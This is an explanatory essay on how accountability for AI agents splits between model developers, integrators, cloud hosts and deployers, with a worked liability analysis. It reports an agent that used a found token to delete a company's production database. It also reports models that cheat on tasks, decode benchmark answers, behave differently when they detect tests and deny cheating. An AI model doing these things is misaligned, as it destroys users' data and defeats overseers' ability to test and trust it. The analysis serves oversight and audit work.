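# Accountability for AI behavior when deployers cannot inspect vendor systems

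## Vendors, deployers and the meaning of accountability

An AI agent is software that takes actions through tools, accounts or equipment as well as producing text. Banks, ministries and utilities now run agents that other firms built. A firm that supplies an AI model or system is a vendor, and an organization that uses it in its own work is a deployer. Most deployers have only black-box access, meaning they can send inputs and see outputs but cannot examine the training data, the vendor's internal records or the model's weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model responds). Many also have nobody on staff who could test the system.

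When an AI agent harms someone, the victim usually turns to the deployer, which may be unable to explain what happened. The vendor may know more about the model but nothing about the victim. How they share responsibility depends on liability law, contracts and sector regulation. Political philosophers have long debated the underlying question of how to assign blame for things that many people did together.

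### The supply chain

An agent passes through several organizations before it affects anyone.

| Party | Role | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Trains the underlying model | Training data, weights, updates, terms of use |
| Cloud host | Runs the model, the finished agent or the deployer's data on its servers | Computing capacity, storage, backups, the commands and credentials its systems accept |
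| Integrator | Builds a finished system on someone else's model and sells it | Choice of model, standing instructions, tools, points at which the agent must wait for human approval |
| Deployer | Uses the agent in its own work | Purpose, data, permissions, supervision, the decision to switch the agent off |
| User | Gives the agent its tasks, usually as the deployer's employee | Individual requests and approvals |
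| Affected person | Bears the result | Very little, beyond a complaint or a legal claim |

One firm can fill several of these roles. A model developer that sells its own coding agent is also an integrator, and some cloud hosts train models. Several integrators may also work in sequence, each building on the previous one's product. The names for these roles also vary. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) calls the integrator a "deployer" and the deployer a "user", and European law has its own definitions.

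Knowledge and control are divided among the firms in this chain. According to Reed and colleagues, model developers know their models' limitations and common failures but do not know how customers will use the models. Integrators adapt the model to the setting where harm occurs, and are often smaller and less technically capable than the developer. The deployer understands its own work best but may never hear of a weakness that someone earlier in the chain found. General-purpose models widen the gap. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) point out in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that a firm can fine-tune such a model (train it further on its own examples) without knowing how the developer built it, and that the developer may not know that the firm has done this or why.

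Reed and colleagues give three reasons why a risk may stay hidden from the deployer. A supplier may know of it and keep it confidential, a supplier may have created it without noticing, or it may come from the interaction between two suppliers' components and appear only once the agent is running. A duty to disclose helps in the first case but does little in the other two, because suppliers cannot disclose risks they do not know about.

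Accountability is harder to establish for agents than for ordinary software because the user sets the goal and the agent chooses the steps, which can include some that nobody at any of these firms foresaw.

### Accountability, moral responsibility and liability

Accountability is the duty to explain one's conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. Moral responsibility concerns whether a person deserves blame. *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (Thompson, 2014) gives the usual criteria: the person's acts or omissions helped to cause the outcome, and the person did not act under compulsion or in ignorance. Thompson argues that an executive who did not foresee a subordinate's particular mistake can still be responsible if such mistakes are common enough that a competent official would have guarded against them. Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm. Some liability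 is strict, meaning that it does not require proof of carelessness.

A person or organization can often have one of these without the others. A manufacturer that settles a lawsuit on confidential terms has met its liability without explaining anything. An engineer who knew of a defect and kept quiet is morally responsible even if the matter never reaches court. A minister who resigns over a junior official's error has answered for someone else's act. People still tend to treat responsibility and liability as the same thing, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* warns that focusing on who must compensate whom leaves out much of what makes the idea of responsibility useful.

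A deployer that cannot inspect its agent usually cannot provide the explanation that accountability requires. Compensation repairs one loss, but to prevent the next, someone has to find out what went wrong and have the power to change it. The party that pays may lack both the information and the power.

### Many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson called the underlying difficulty the "problem of many hands". So many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible for the result. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, Thompson (1980) rejected the two customary answers, the hierarchical one that blames whoever is at the top and the collective one that blames the organization as a whole, arguing that both distort the idea of responsibility. He proposed asking what each official caused and chose, and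 then testing the official's excuses.

Thompson's later article examines a disaster involving several companies. In April 2010 a rig drilling for BP exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and releasing nearly 5 million barrels of oil. A national commission traced the blowout to identifiable mistakes by BP, Halliburton and Transocean. The oversight agency had conflicting tasks, because it both promoted and regulated offshore drilling. Thompson argues that describing the failure more narrowly makes it easier to find who is responsible, since nobody in particular caused "the environmental harm" but particular people did skip particular precautions. Even then, the damage is greater than anything one person could fairly be blamed for. Thompson therefore proposes appointing overseers in advance whose only job is to monitor the structure and correct it, so that everyone knows whom to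 ask about the next failure.

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the argument to computing. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), which revisits her work for machine learning, lists the four barriers to accountability she described. The first is many hands. The second is treating "bugs" as unavoidable, so nobody is blamed for software errors. The third is using the computer as a scapegoat, as if it were a moral actor. The fourth is ownership without liability, where firms hold property rights in software but decline to answer for the harm it does. Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas teaching site, applies the list to the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s.

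The problem is harder with firms than with officials in one respect. A senior person in a single organization can order everyone to open their files, but nobody has that authority across an AI supply chain. Each firm owes the others what its contract says, and the affected person typically has a contract with at most one of them. Reed and colleagues call the result "accountability fragmentation". They would keep the deployer primarily responsible in regulated sectors, while asking regulators to consider what each supplier contributed, knew and could have prevented. Microsoft, a cloud host and AI vendor, funded the research project behind their paper, which may be relevant when weighing the proposal to keep deployers primarily responsible.

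### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small company that makes software car rental businesses use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026, it lost its production database, the live database its customers depended on. Its founder, Crane, published a first-hand account the next day, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

Four organizations were involved in the event. Anthropic developed the underlying model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anysphere, the integrator, made the coding agent Cursor. PocketOS was the deployer. Railway, a cloud host, stored the PocketOS database and its backups.

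By Crane's account, the agent was doing a routine job in a staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It searched for an access token, which works like a password, and found one in a file unrelated to the job. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it could also be used to delete storage volumes. The agent used it to send Railway one command that deleted the volume holding the production data. This took nine seconds. The backups were in the same volume and seemed to be gone too, which left PocketOS with a copy three months old. On Saturday morning, renters arrived to collect cars from businesses that no longer had any record of them, and Crane spent the day helping those businesses rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

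Railway recovered the data that weekend and published a reply by Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The reply conceded that a person who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, whereas the same command sent by a program took effect at once. Railway has since applied the delay to both. Railway also kept separate disaster backups off site, and the deletion had only made the ordinary backups look unavailable.

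The two accounts conflict on whether Railway's tokens could be limited. Crane wrote that they could not and that every token was in effect a master key. Abdelwahab answered that narrower tokens existed and that PocketOS's token had the broadest scope available, though he granted that the process for creating tokens "didn't make it obvious which one to pick". According to Railway's description, a token limited to the staging environment was possible and would have kept the agent away from production. Crane's complaint is still partly right, because Railway's workspace and project tokens restrict where a token works but not which operations it permits.

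Any of the four companies could probably have prevented the loss or made it trivial. PocketOS could have kept the token out of files the agent could read, chosen a token with narrower permissions, and stored a recent backup with a different company. The Freedom of the Press Foundation attributes the loss partly to a decision to give the agent access to production. That is a little harsh if Crane's account is right, because he says the agent found the access by itself and PocketOS would never have stored the token had it known what the token could do. Railway could have delayed the deletion, as it did for website users. It made that change within days, which suggests that doing so was not difficult. Anysphere could have made Cursor require a person's approval before any destructive command. Crane quotes Cursor's documentation as advertising guardrails of this sort. He says the agent also had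 written instructions against destructive commands, but he describes such instructions as "advisory, not enforcing". Anthropic could perhaps have trained the model to stop and ask, though we can't tell from one incident whether a different model would have behaved better under the same conditions.

When Crane asked the agent why it had done this, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, and had violated every principle it was given. Crane published this reply. The "confession", which the press emphasized, is weak evidence because, as Reed and colleagues note, a language model asked for its reasoning will produce a plausible explanation that may not be true. The command itself and the token's permissions are much stronger evidence.

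The public explanations came from the deployer and the cloud host. *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026) reported that ABC News had asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from either when it published *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Crane left the model developer's responsibility for a later article. So, at least in the first days, the two firms whose products had selected the action had explained nothing in public. SpaceX has since bought Cursor for $60 billion, completing the acquisition in August 2026, according to *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor* (Moon, 2026).

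Nissenbaum's barriers are easy to see in what people said afterwards. Railway's chief executive told ABC News that a "rogue customer AI" was to blame, faulting both the machine and the customer, but admitted in the same statement that the delay was missing. *Incident 1469* (2026), an entry in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, lists Cursor, Anysphere and Anthropic as alleged developers and PocketOS and Crane as deployers. It includes Railway's interface among the implicated systems but does not list Railway as a developer or deployer. An automatic classifier entered "AI" as the main cause. Leib's report mistakenly described Cursor as Railway's product, and if a national news organization can get this wrong, a car rental clerk has little chance of working out who made the agent.

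### Four causes of harm

Harm from an agent can start in four places, and the party able to correct it differs each time.

A **flaw in the model** is a fault in what the model developer trained. It may be an ordinary malfunction, such as misreading a date, or misaligned behavior, in which the agent pursues something other than what its developer and deployer intended. For example, an agent may conceal a failed test so that its work appears finished. Only the model developer can retrain the model, and the flaw may affect every integrator that uses the model. Deployers have limited means of finding such a flaw by testing.

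A **flaw in the integrator's design** lies in what surrounds the model, such as the standing instructions, the tools or a missing approval step. The same model might do no harm in a better-designed product.

Deployers contribute to the risk when they give an agent excessive permissions. An agent that can read a file of passwords it doesn't need, or issue payments when its job is to draft them, can do more damage than one with only the access its work requires. The deployer can narrow these permissions without understanding the model, if the systems it rents allow this and make the choice clear.

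**Misuse** occurs when a person uses the agent for a harmful or forbidden purpose, as when a bank clerk has it look up a former partner's account. The agent may work exactly as its makers intended.

A rough way to separate them is to imagine changing one element and ask whether the harm would still have happened. In the PocketOS case, nobody has suggested misuse. Excessive permissions clearly contributed, and if Crane describes Cursor's setup correctly, so did a design that let a destructive command through without approval. The model's contribution is less certain. The agent was still pursuing its assigned task, but by a means nobody had authorized, which puts its behavior somewhere between a malfunction and misalignment. Railway's instant deletion does not fit neatly into any of the four categories. It was a weakness in a system the agent acted on, and it allowed a bad command to disrupt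 the weekend for dozens of people who had never heard of Railway.

### The utility and the clinic

A hypothetical public electricity utility with no machine-learning staff buys an agent from an integrator to schedule disconnections of customers who have not paid. The integrator built the agent on a model that a developer in another country trained and continues to update. The utility gives the agent access to its billing records and to the system that issues disconnection orders. The utility's staff can see the agent's inputs and outputs, but not the processing in between.

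One of the customers is a clinic, which has a supply contract with the utility but none with the integrator or the model developer. The agent puts the clinic on the disconnection schedule, for reasons nobody yet knows, and the clinic loses power.

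## What a deployer can and cannot learn about a vendor's model

The utility's staff can give the agent the clinic's billing record again and see whether it still schedules the disconnection. If it does, they can change one detail at a time, such as the amount overdue or the customer category, until the decision changes. That might show which detail mattered, but not whether the integrator already knew about the problem or whether the model has changed since last week.

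### Levels of access

How much an examiner can find depends on what the vendor gives access to. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the following levels of access.

| Access | What the examiner gets | Failures it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs | Frequent errors, and rarer ones that someone thought to look for |
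| Partial ("grey-box") | Some internal information, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next word | Near misses, where the model almost chose the wrong action |
| Full ("white-box") | Weights, internal activity and the ability to retrain the model | Rare failures that only a targeted search finds, and dangerous abilities that ordinary requests do not bring out |
| Documents and staff ("outside-the-box") | Training data, code, internal test results, people who can explain them | Faults that come from the data or from design decisions, and weaknesses the vendor already knows about |

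An agent can receive far more inputs than anyone can try, so black-box testers have to guess which ones matter. Casper and colleagues describe two other weaknesses of black-box testing. A tester who sees only outputs can't distinguish the model's behavior from the effect of the filters around it, so a utility that sees its agent refuse a dangerous command doesn't know whether the model or a filter stopped it. And a developer that knows the test questions can correct the answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

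Vendors have reasons to resist giving more access. Google told the European Union in 2021 that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than reading its source code. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated, but they take the risk of leaks more seriously and suggest arrangements that would let an auditor run any analysis on a model without being able to copy it.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least black-box access. Anyone can query a system repeatedly, and the answers come from the product itself rather than from a description of it. The paper also treats the results as guaranteed to match the system's behavior in practice. This claim now looks too strong, because some models behave differently when they detect a test.

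*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025) describes an Anthropic experiment that compared levels of access. The researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden aim, exploiting known errors in the scoring system used in its training, and asked four teams to investigate it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data all found the aim. The fourth could only query the model and did not find it. One team's failure is weak evidence, but most deployers are in a worse position than that team, whose members were specialists who knew to look for something wrong.

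A utility with no machine-learning staff would learn little from a copy of a model's weights. It would probably learn more from the integrator's list of failed tests, which a competent manager can read in an afternoon. Unpublished records can also change an expert's opinion. METR, an evaluation organization, thought less of Anthropic's monitoring after seeing examples that are not public. If a model is open-weight, meaning its developer publishes the weights, a deployer can hire someone to examine its internals but may get no account of its training data.

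### The accountability horizon

Asking for documents works only if the deployer knows whom to ask. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, use the term "accountability horizon" for the point in a supply chain beyond which a firm cannot see. A firm generally knows the organizations it deals with directly, and perhaps the ones those organizations deal with. The utility knows its integrator and may know which model the integrator uses. If the agent also sends addresses to an outside mapping service, the utility may never find out.

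The developer also knows little about how its customers use the model, so Cobbe and colleagues conclude that in many cases nobody can assess the risk of the whole supply chain. They doubt that regulation built on risk assessments suits such chains. A firm that can't see who depends on it also doesn't know which records to keep for them.

The chain of suppliers can change from one task to the next. In an example from Cobbe and colleagues, a service that detects a face in a video passes the image to a separate recognition service, which may trigger a third system that raises an alert. If the video contains no face, the second and third systems are not used. A supplier list that the deployer made at the time of purchase may therefore omit the supplier involved in the request that caused harm. Agents probably make this worse, because they can bring in a new service halfway through a task. *Regulating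 AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that agents widen the existing information gaps between model developers, integrators and deployers.

Standing instructions are hidden in much the same way. *Position is Power* (2025), a study of bias in language models, points out that every firm in the chain can add its own instructions to the model and can see only those. If the integrator told the agent to reduce unpaid bills as fast as possible, that instruction could have led the agent to put the clinic on the schedule, and the utility would see only the schedule.

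A deployer can learn a little more from public sources. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, built an automated search that started from 36 model developers, went through more than 13,000 public documents and found relationships among about 9,700 organizations. Public documents leave out private deals, and the coverage is densest around the large developers. The utility could probably find out who finances its model developer. It would probably find little about a regional integrator, and would have to rely on the questions its contract entitles it to ask.

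### What a clean test shows

Without documents, the deployer has to rely on testing, and ruling out rare failures takes many tests. Suppose an agent fails in a fraction *p* of cases. If the tests are independent, the chance that *n* in a row pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance equals 5% when *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which for large *n* is very close to 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. After *n* tests without a failure, the tester can therefore rule out failure rates above 3/*n* with 95% confidence, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

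| Tests, all passed | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Failures a day at that rate, for an agent taking 10,000 actions a day |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 60 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

If a deployer runs 500 tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.6%, or 60 failures a day at 10,000 requests a day. The true rate may be much lower, even zero. Lowering the bound to 1 in 10,000 requires about 30,000 tests without a failure, which is 1,000 hours of work if a person takes two minutes to judge each one. If one of *n* tests fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, which for 500 tests is 0.95%, or 95 failures a day.

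An agent that fails once in 10,000 actions will pass a 500-case acceptance test about 95% of the time. Such a test can catch a bad product, but deployers learn almost nothing from it about rare failures, and cutting off a clinic may well be one of those.

### Why even 30,000 clean tests can mislead

The rule of three assumes that the tests are a random sample of the agent's real work, which they seldom are. Gardhouse and colleagues recount experiments in which Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. The first attempt lost money, but performance in Anthropic's own offices improved substantially with better models and a second agent supervising as "CEO". The same system then did worse because it had new customers at the *Wall Street Journal*, where it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

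*Quickly assessing reward hacking like behavior in LLMs*, which tested models that are now old, found that cheating rates were quite sensitive to simple variations in the instructions, and that OpenAI's o3 often cheated even when the instructions forbade it. The usual explanation is that developers reward a model for results during training. As NIST, the US standards agency, explains, the model can then settle on unintended solutions that earn a high reward, which researchers call reward hacking. How often this happens depends heavily on the task. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts on an early version of one set of programming tasks. It would be a mistake to apply either that figure or a low figure from another task to billing.

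A harder problem is that an agent may recognize a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were tests. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and the human comparison group 0.92, though models have improved a great deal since. Both Gemini and the humans did better on transcripts of agents at work than on ordinary chats.

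Recognizing a test can change how a model behaves in it. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues trained o3 to avoid covert actions, such as withholding information from its users, in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI. The rate of these actions in tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested, and the researchers found that this awareness itself reduced covert actions, while its absence increased them. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use, though it is hard to say how much.

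According to MIRI, Anthropic had found by March 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking, then located the answers online and decoded them. The same model was running inside Cursor when PocketOS lost its database a month later, although nobody has suggested that the agent mistook PocketOS for a test.

A deployer's homemade tests are probably easier for a model to recognize than a laboratory's, especially if they use obvious placeholder names and addresses. Old customer records with the names changed would be better. Questioning the agent afterwards is a poor substitute for either kind of test. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reported that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked.

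### Silent updates and substituted models

Test results also go out of date when the model changes. Most agents send requests to their model over the internet through an interface called an API. Each request names a model, but the deployer can't see what is actually running. The developer may have updated the model, a cloud host may be running a compressed copy to save money, or the integrator may have switched to a cheaper model. Cobbe and colleagues note that vendors' contracts often reserve the right to change or withdraw a service at will, and that customers may lack the information or capacity to reassess it after an update.

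*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) was an early demonstration that a model's performance can change between versions. It put the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. Accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, about the level of random guessing. A firm that had tested the service in the spring and relied on it for this task would have received far less accurate answers from the June version.

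Statistical tests can detect some of these changes from outside. Gao, Liang and Guestrin designed one in *Model Equality Testing* (2024). The tester sends a set of prompts several times to the API and several times to a trusted copy of the model, since a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. The test then measures how similar the answers are to one another:

similarity within the API's answers + similarity within the trusted copy's answers − 2 × similarity between the two groups

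If both sets of answers come from the same model, the result should be close to zero. A result too large to be due to chance means the models differ. With an average of only ten answers per prompt, the method detected a typical alteration about 77% of the time. Gao and colleagues then applied it to 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed statistically from those of Meta's published weights.

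Some of the eleven may have served their customers well despite the difference. The bigger limitation is that the comparison needs a trusted copy, which exists only for open-weight models. For a closed model, the deployer can save a set of answers on the day it accepts the system and compare later answers with those. This detects a change but doesn't reveal which model was there originally. Deployers also need to plan for false alarms, because a weekly check at the usual 5% threshold will produce two or three a year when nothing has changed.

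A vendor can make it harder to detect that it has substituted a cheaper model, for example by sending that model only some of the requests. Cai, Shi and colleagues examined several such tactics in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) and found that tests based on text alone struggle to detect subtle substitutions. The probabilities a model assigns to each word give stronger evidence, but many vendors don't release them. None of these methods tests for rare dangerous actions. An update could make an agent more likely to delete a database while leaving its ordinary answers almost unchanged.

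### What published information adds

A deployer can supplement its own tests with published information, including what developers disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores developers out of 100 on how much they disclose, so a high score does not mean that a model is safe. The average score was 40.69, and IBM's 95 was the highest in the index's history. The average was 58 the previous year, but the drop is partly because the researchers changed the questions and added companies. Seven companies prepared their own reports, and the research team compiled six more. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power and what happens after release, the last of which is probably what a deployer would most like to know.

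Independent test results are more directly useful. In December 2026, the AI security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a measure of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. For each of 20 models, it gives the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating here includes tampering with the scoring, meeting a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case in which a user asked an agent to free space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion.

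| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% | Gray Swan |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% | Gray Swan |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% | Faisal |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% | Faisal |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% | Gray Swan |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% | Faisal |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% | Gray Swan |
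| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% | Faisal |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% | Faisal |

The margins of error are wide. The interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so differences between adjacent ranks mean little, but the gap between 4% and 50% is too large to dismiss in this way. Models from the same developer also differ greatly, so the vendor's name is a poor guide to how often a model cheats. If an integrator replaced Gemini 4 Neon with Gemini 3.8 Flash without telling its customers, they would get a model that cheated almost eight times as often in these tests, and they might notice only that the agent had become faster.

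A model can do well on one hazard and badly on another. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that in a series of 15 attacks, the chance that at least one succeeded was 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. For an agent that reads customers' emails, resistance to prompt injection may matter more than the cheating rate.

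Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train on them, and pays for the public tests itself. It also sells private evaluations to developers, under a written policy on conflicts of interest. Its figures show how a model behaves in Gray Swan's scenarios, without the integrator's instructions and tools. They can help an integrator choose or question a model, but they can't replace tests of the finished agent.

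### What the deployer can control and record

The deployer has much more control over what the agent can access than over how it behaves. The utility could let its agent draft disconnection orders and have a separate, simple program issue them. That program could refuse any order against a clinic and stop after 200 orders in a day. These limits work whatever the agent's failure rate, and the utility can test them completely because an ordinary programmer can read every line. They have to sit outside the agent, because an instruction to spare clinics is only another input to the model, which may not follow it.

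Human approval is a weaker safeguard at high volume. Checking 10,000 actions at 30 seconds each takes 83 hours, a full day's work for more than ten people, and most of them would soon approve actions without reading them. It makes sense to reserve approval for actions that are hard to reverse. The approver also needs to see the underlying record, because an agent that has misread an account will probably write a convincing summary based on that misreading.

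Version pinning prevents some silent updates. Where a vendor offers dated versions of a model, the deployer or integrator can request a specific one instead of the newest. But the vendor can retire that version, the filters and tools around the model can change while the model stays the same, and the deployer usually depends on the integrator to pin the version. Pinning also delays fixes. Still, it gives the utility a chance to rerun its tests before a new version starts scheduling disconnections.

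Logs matter most after something has gone wrong. A useful log records the time of each action, the person or event that started the task, the model version, the data the agent read, the exact command it sent, the credential it used and the name of anyone who approved it. The deployer should collect as much of this as possible from its own billing and control systems and store it where the agent cannot edit it. If the only log is on the integrator's servers, the deployer may have to request it in the middle of a dispute.

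Deployers can also use logs to test the agent on live work. If staff check 500 randomly chosen actions a day, they will have checked 30,000 in 60 days. Because these actions are real work, the agent is unlikely to behave as if it were being tested. The resulting bound on the failure rate holds only if the version doesn't change and staff can recognize a bad action. Staff will find some failures only after a customer has been harmed, so it makes sense to start with actions that are easy to undo.

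In the clinic's case, the first thing to check is what the agent read. If the billing record wrongly showed six months of unpaid bills, the fault probably lies with the utility. If the record was correct, the utility can run it through the same pinned version a hundred times. If the clinic ends up on the schedule in four of those runs, the utility has good evidence of a fault in the model or in the integrator's design, though it still can't tell which.

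## How the division of losses changes what each party does

Even if the utility can show that its agent made the mistake, someone has to pay for the clinic's losses. The rule that decides who pays also affects what each party does to prevent the next accident. A vendor that expects to pay for harm has a reason to look for rare failures before it sells the agent, and a utility that expects to pay has a reason to restrict what the agent can do. Economists and lawyers worked out most of the theory in the 1960s and 1970s, using examples such as drivers and cyclists, and it carries over fairly well to AI agents. To keep the arithmetic simple, this section treats the model developer and the integrator as one vendor unless noted.

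### The cheapest cost avoider

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that a loss should fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", whoever could have avoided it at the lowest cost. The aim is to minimize the combined cost of accidents and precautions, so spending $50,000 a year to remove a risk that costs $10,000 a year would be a mistake.

The test works well when one party controls nearly all of the risk. In an example from Shavell's *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (2002), a water main bursts and floods a basement. The victim could probably have done little to prevent it, so the water company should pay. One party seldom has that much control over the risk from an AI agent. In the PocketOS case, four companies shared control.

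### A worked example

Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that the utility's agent will wrongly disconnect a clinic and cause $1,000,000 of harm. The vendor can spend $20,000 a year testing the agent on unusual accounts, which cuts the probability to 4%. The utility can spend $10,000 a year on a separate program that blocks disconnection orders against clinics. Its list of clinics is incomplete, so the program only halves the probability. With both precautions, the probability is 2%.

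| Who takes care | Cost of care | Yearly probability | Expected harm | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | 10% | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Vendor only | $20,000 | 4% | $40,000 | $60,000 |
| Utility only | $10,000 | 5% | $50,000 | $60,000 |
| Both | $30,000 | 2% | $20,000 | $50,000 |

The best result is for both the vendor and the deployer to take care. Calabresi's test, which places the loss on the cheapest cost avoider, can't produce that result here because the two parties tie, and placing the whole loss on either one leaves the other with no reason to take care.

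### Why no percentage split works

One compromise is to divide the loss, with the vendor paying a fraction *s* of any harm and the utility paying the rest. If the utility is already careful, the vendor's testing lowers the expected harm from $50,000 to $20,000, which saves the vendor *s* × $30,000. Testing costs $20,000, so it pays only if *s* is at least two thirds. If the vendor is already careful, the utility's program lowers the expected harm from $40,000 to $20,000, which saves the utility (1 − *s*) × $20,000. The program costs $10,000, so it pays only if the utility's share is at least one half. These two shares add up to more than the whole loss, so no division makes it worthwhile for each party to be careful when the other is.

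| Vendor's share | Vendor's saving from care costing $20,000 | Utility's saving from care costing $10,000 | Who takes care |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | $20,000 | Utility only |
| 40% | $12,000 | $12,000 | Utility only |
| 60% | $18,000 | $8,000 | One of them |
| 70% | $21,000 | $6,000 | Vendor only |
| 100% | $30,000 | $0 | Vendor only |

The savings in the table are what each party gains by taking care when the other is already careful. At 60%, each party will take care only if the other does not. One of them ends up taking care, and which one depends on what each expects of the other. Every split therefore costs $60,000 in total.

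The economist Bengt Holmström proved a general version of this in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982). Suppose that several people produce something together and divide its value, *y*, so that person *i* receives *s*ᵢ(*y*). According to notes headed *Holmstrom (1999)*, each person will put in the right amount of effort only if they gain a full dollar from each extra dollar the team produces, so the slope of every *s*ᵢ has to equal 1. But the shares add up to *y*, so their slopes add up to 1, and they can't each equal 1 when there are two or more people. A more complicated formula doesn't help, because a team can reach any of the same results with fixed shares, as Iwata shows in *Team production and constant share*.

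Holmström's result concerns effort that people can vary by small amounts. When care is a yes-or-no choice, as in the example, a fixed split can work if the precautions are cheap enough. If the vendor's testing cost $12,000, the vendor would need to bear only 40% of the loss to have reason to test, and a 45/55 split would give both parties reason to take care. But nobody setting the percentages would know the costs this well, and the right split would differ from one agent to the next.

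The first of two solutions is to stop requiring the payments to add up to the loss. If the vendor and the utility each had to pay the full $1,000,000, one to the clinic and the other to the state, both would take care. An extra payment of about $167,000 on top of the loss would be just enough if the law divided the total correctly. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, points out that such schemes work for people who are indifferent to risk but not in general for people who dislike it. These schemes would also give the vendor and the utility both a reason to settle with the clinic before the state found out.

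### A rule that does work

The second solution is to check what one of the parties did. Suppose the vendor bears the loss unless the utility failed to run the blocking program, in which case the utility bears it. Running the program costs the utility $10,000, and skipping it means an expected loss of at least $40,000, so the utility runs it. The vendor then knows it will bear any remaining harm, which is $50,000 a year without testing and $20,000 with it. The tests cost $20,000, so the vendor tests as well. Including the utility's $10,000, the total is $50,000, the lowest possible.

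Lawyers call this strict liability with a defense of contributory negligence. In *Liability for accidents*, Shavell (2008) credits J. P. Brown (1973) with the first proof that such rules lead both sides to take the right care. Shavell's two parties are an injurer and a victim. Here the clinic can do almost nothing, and the utility takes the victim's place because it bears the loss if it can't pass it on.

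The reverse rule would also work in theory. If the utility bore the loss unless the vendor had failed to test properly, the vendor would test to avoid paying, and the utility would run its program to reduce the losses it still had to bear. But the reverse rule would be harder to apply, because a court would struggle to judge whether the vendor had tested enough, while it can establish fairly easily whether the utility ran a program that blocked orders against clinics.

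Courts also cannot see some kinds of care, such as how often a driver looks in the rear-view mirror, an example Shavell gives. A driver who is liable only for breaking a definite standard will meet the standard and may neglect the mirror, but a driver who pays for every accident has a reason to check the mirror too. Much of a model developer's care is also hidden from courts, including how the firm chose its training data, whether an engineer followed up an odd result, and how long anyone searched for a failure that might not exist. The party whose care nobody can verify should therefore bear the remaining loss, while the other party avoids it by meeting a standard that a court can check.

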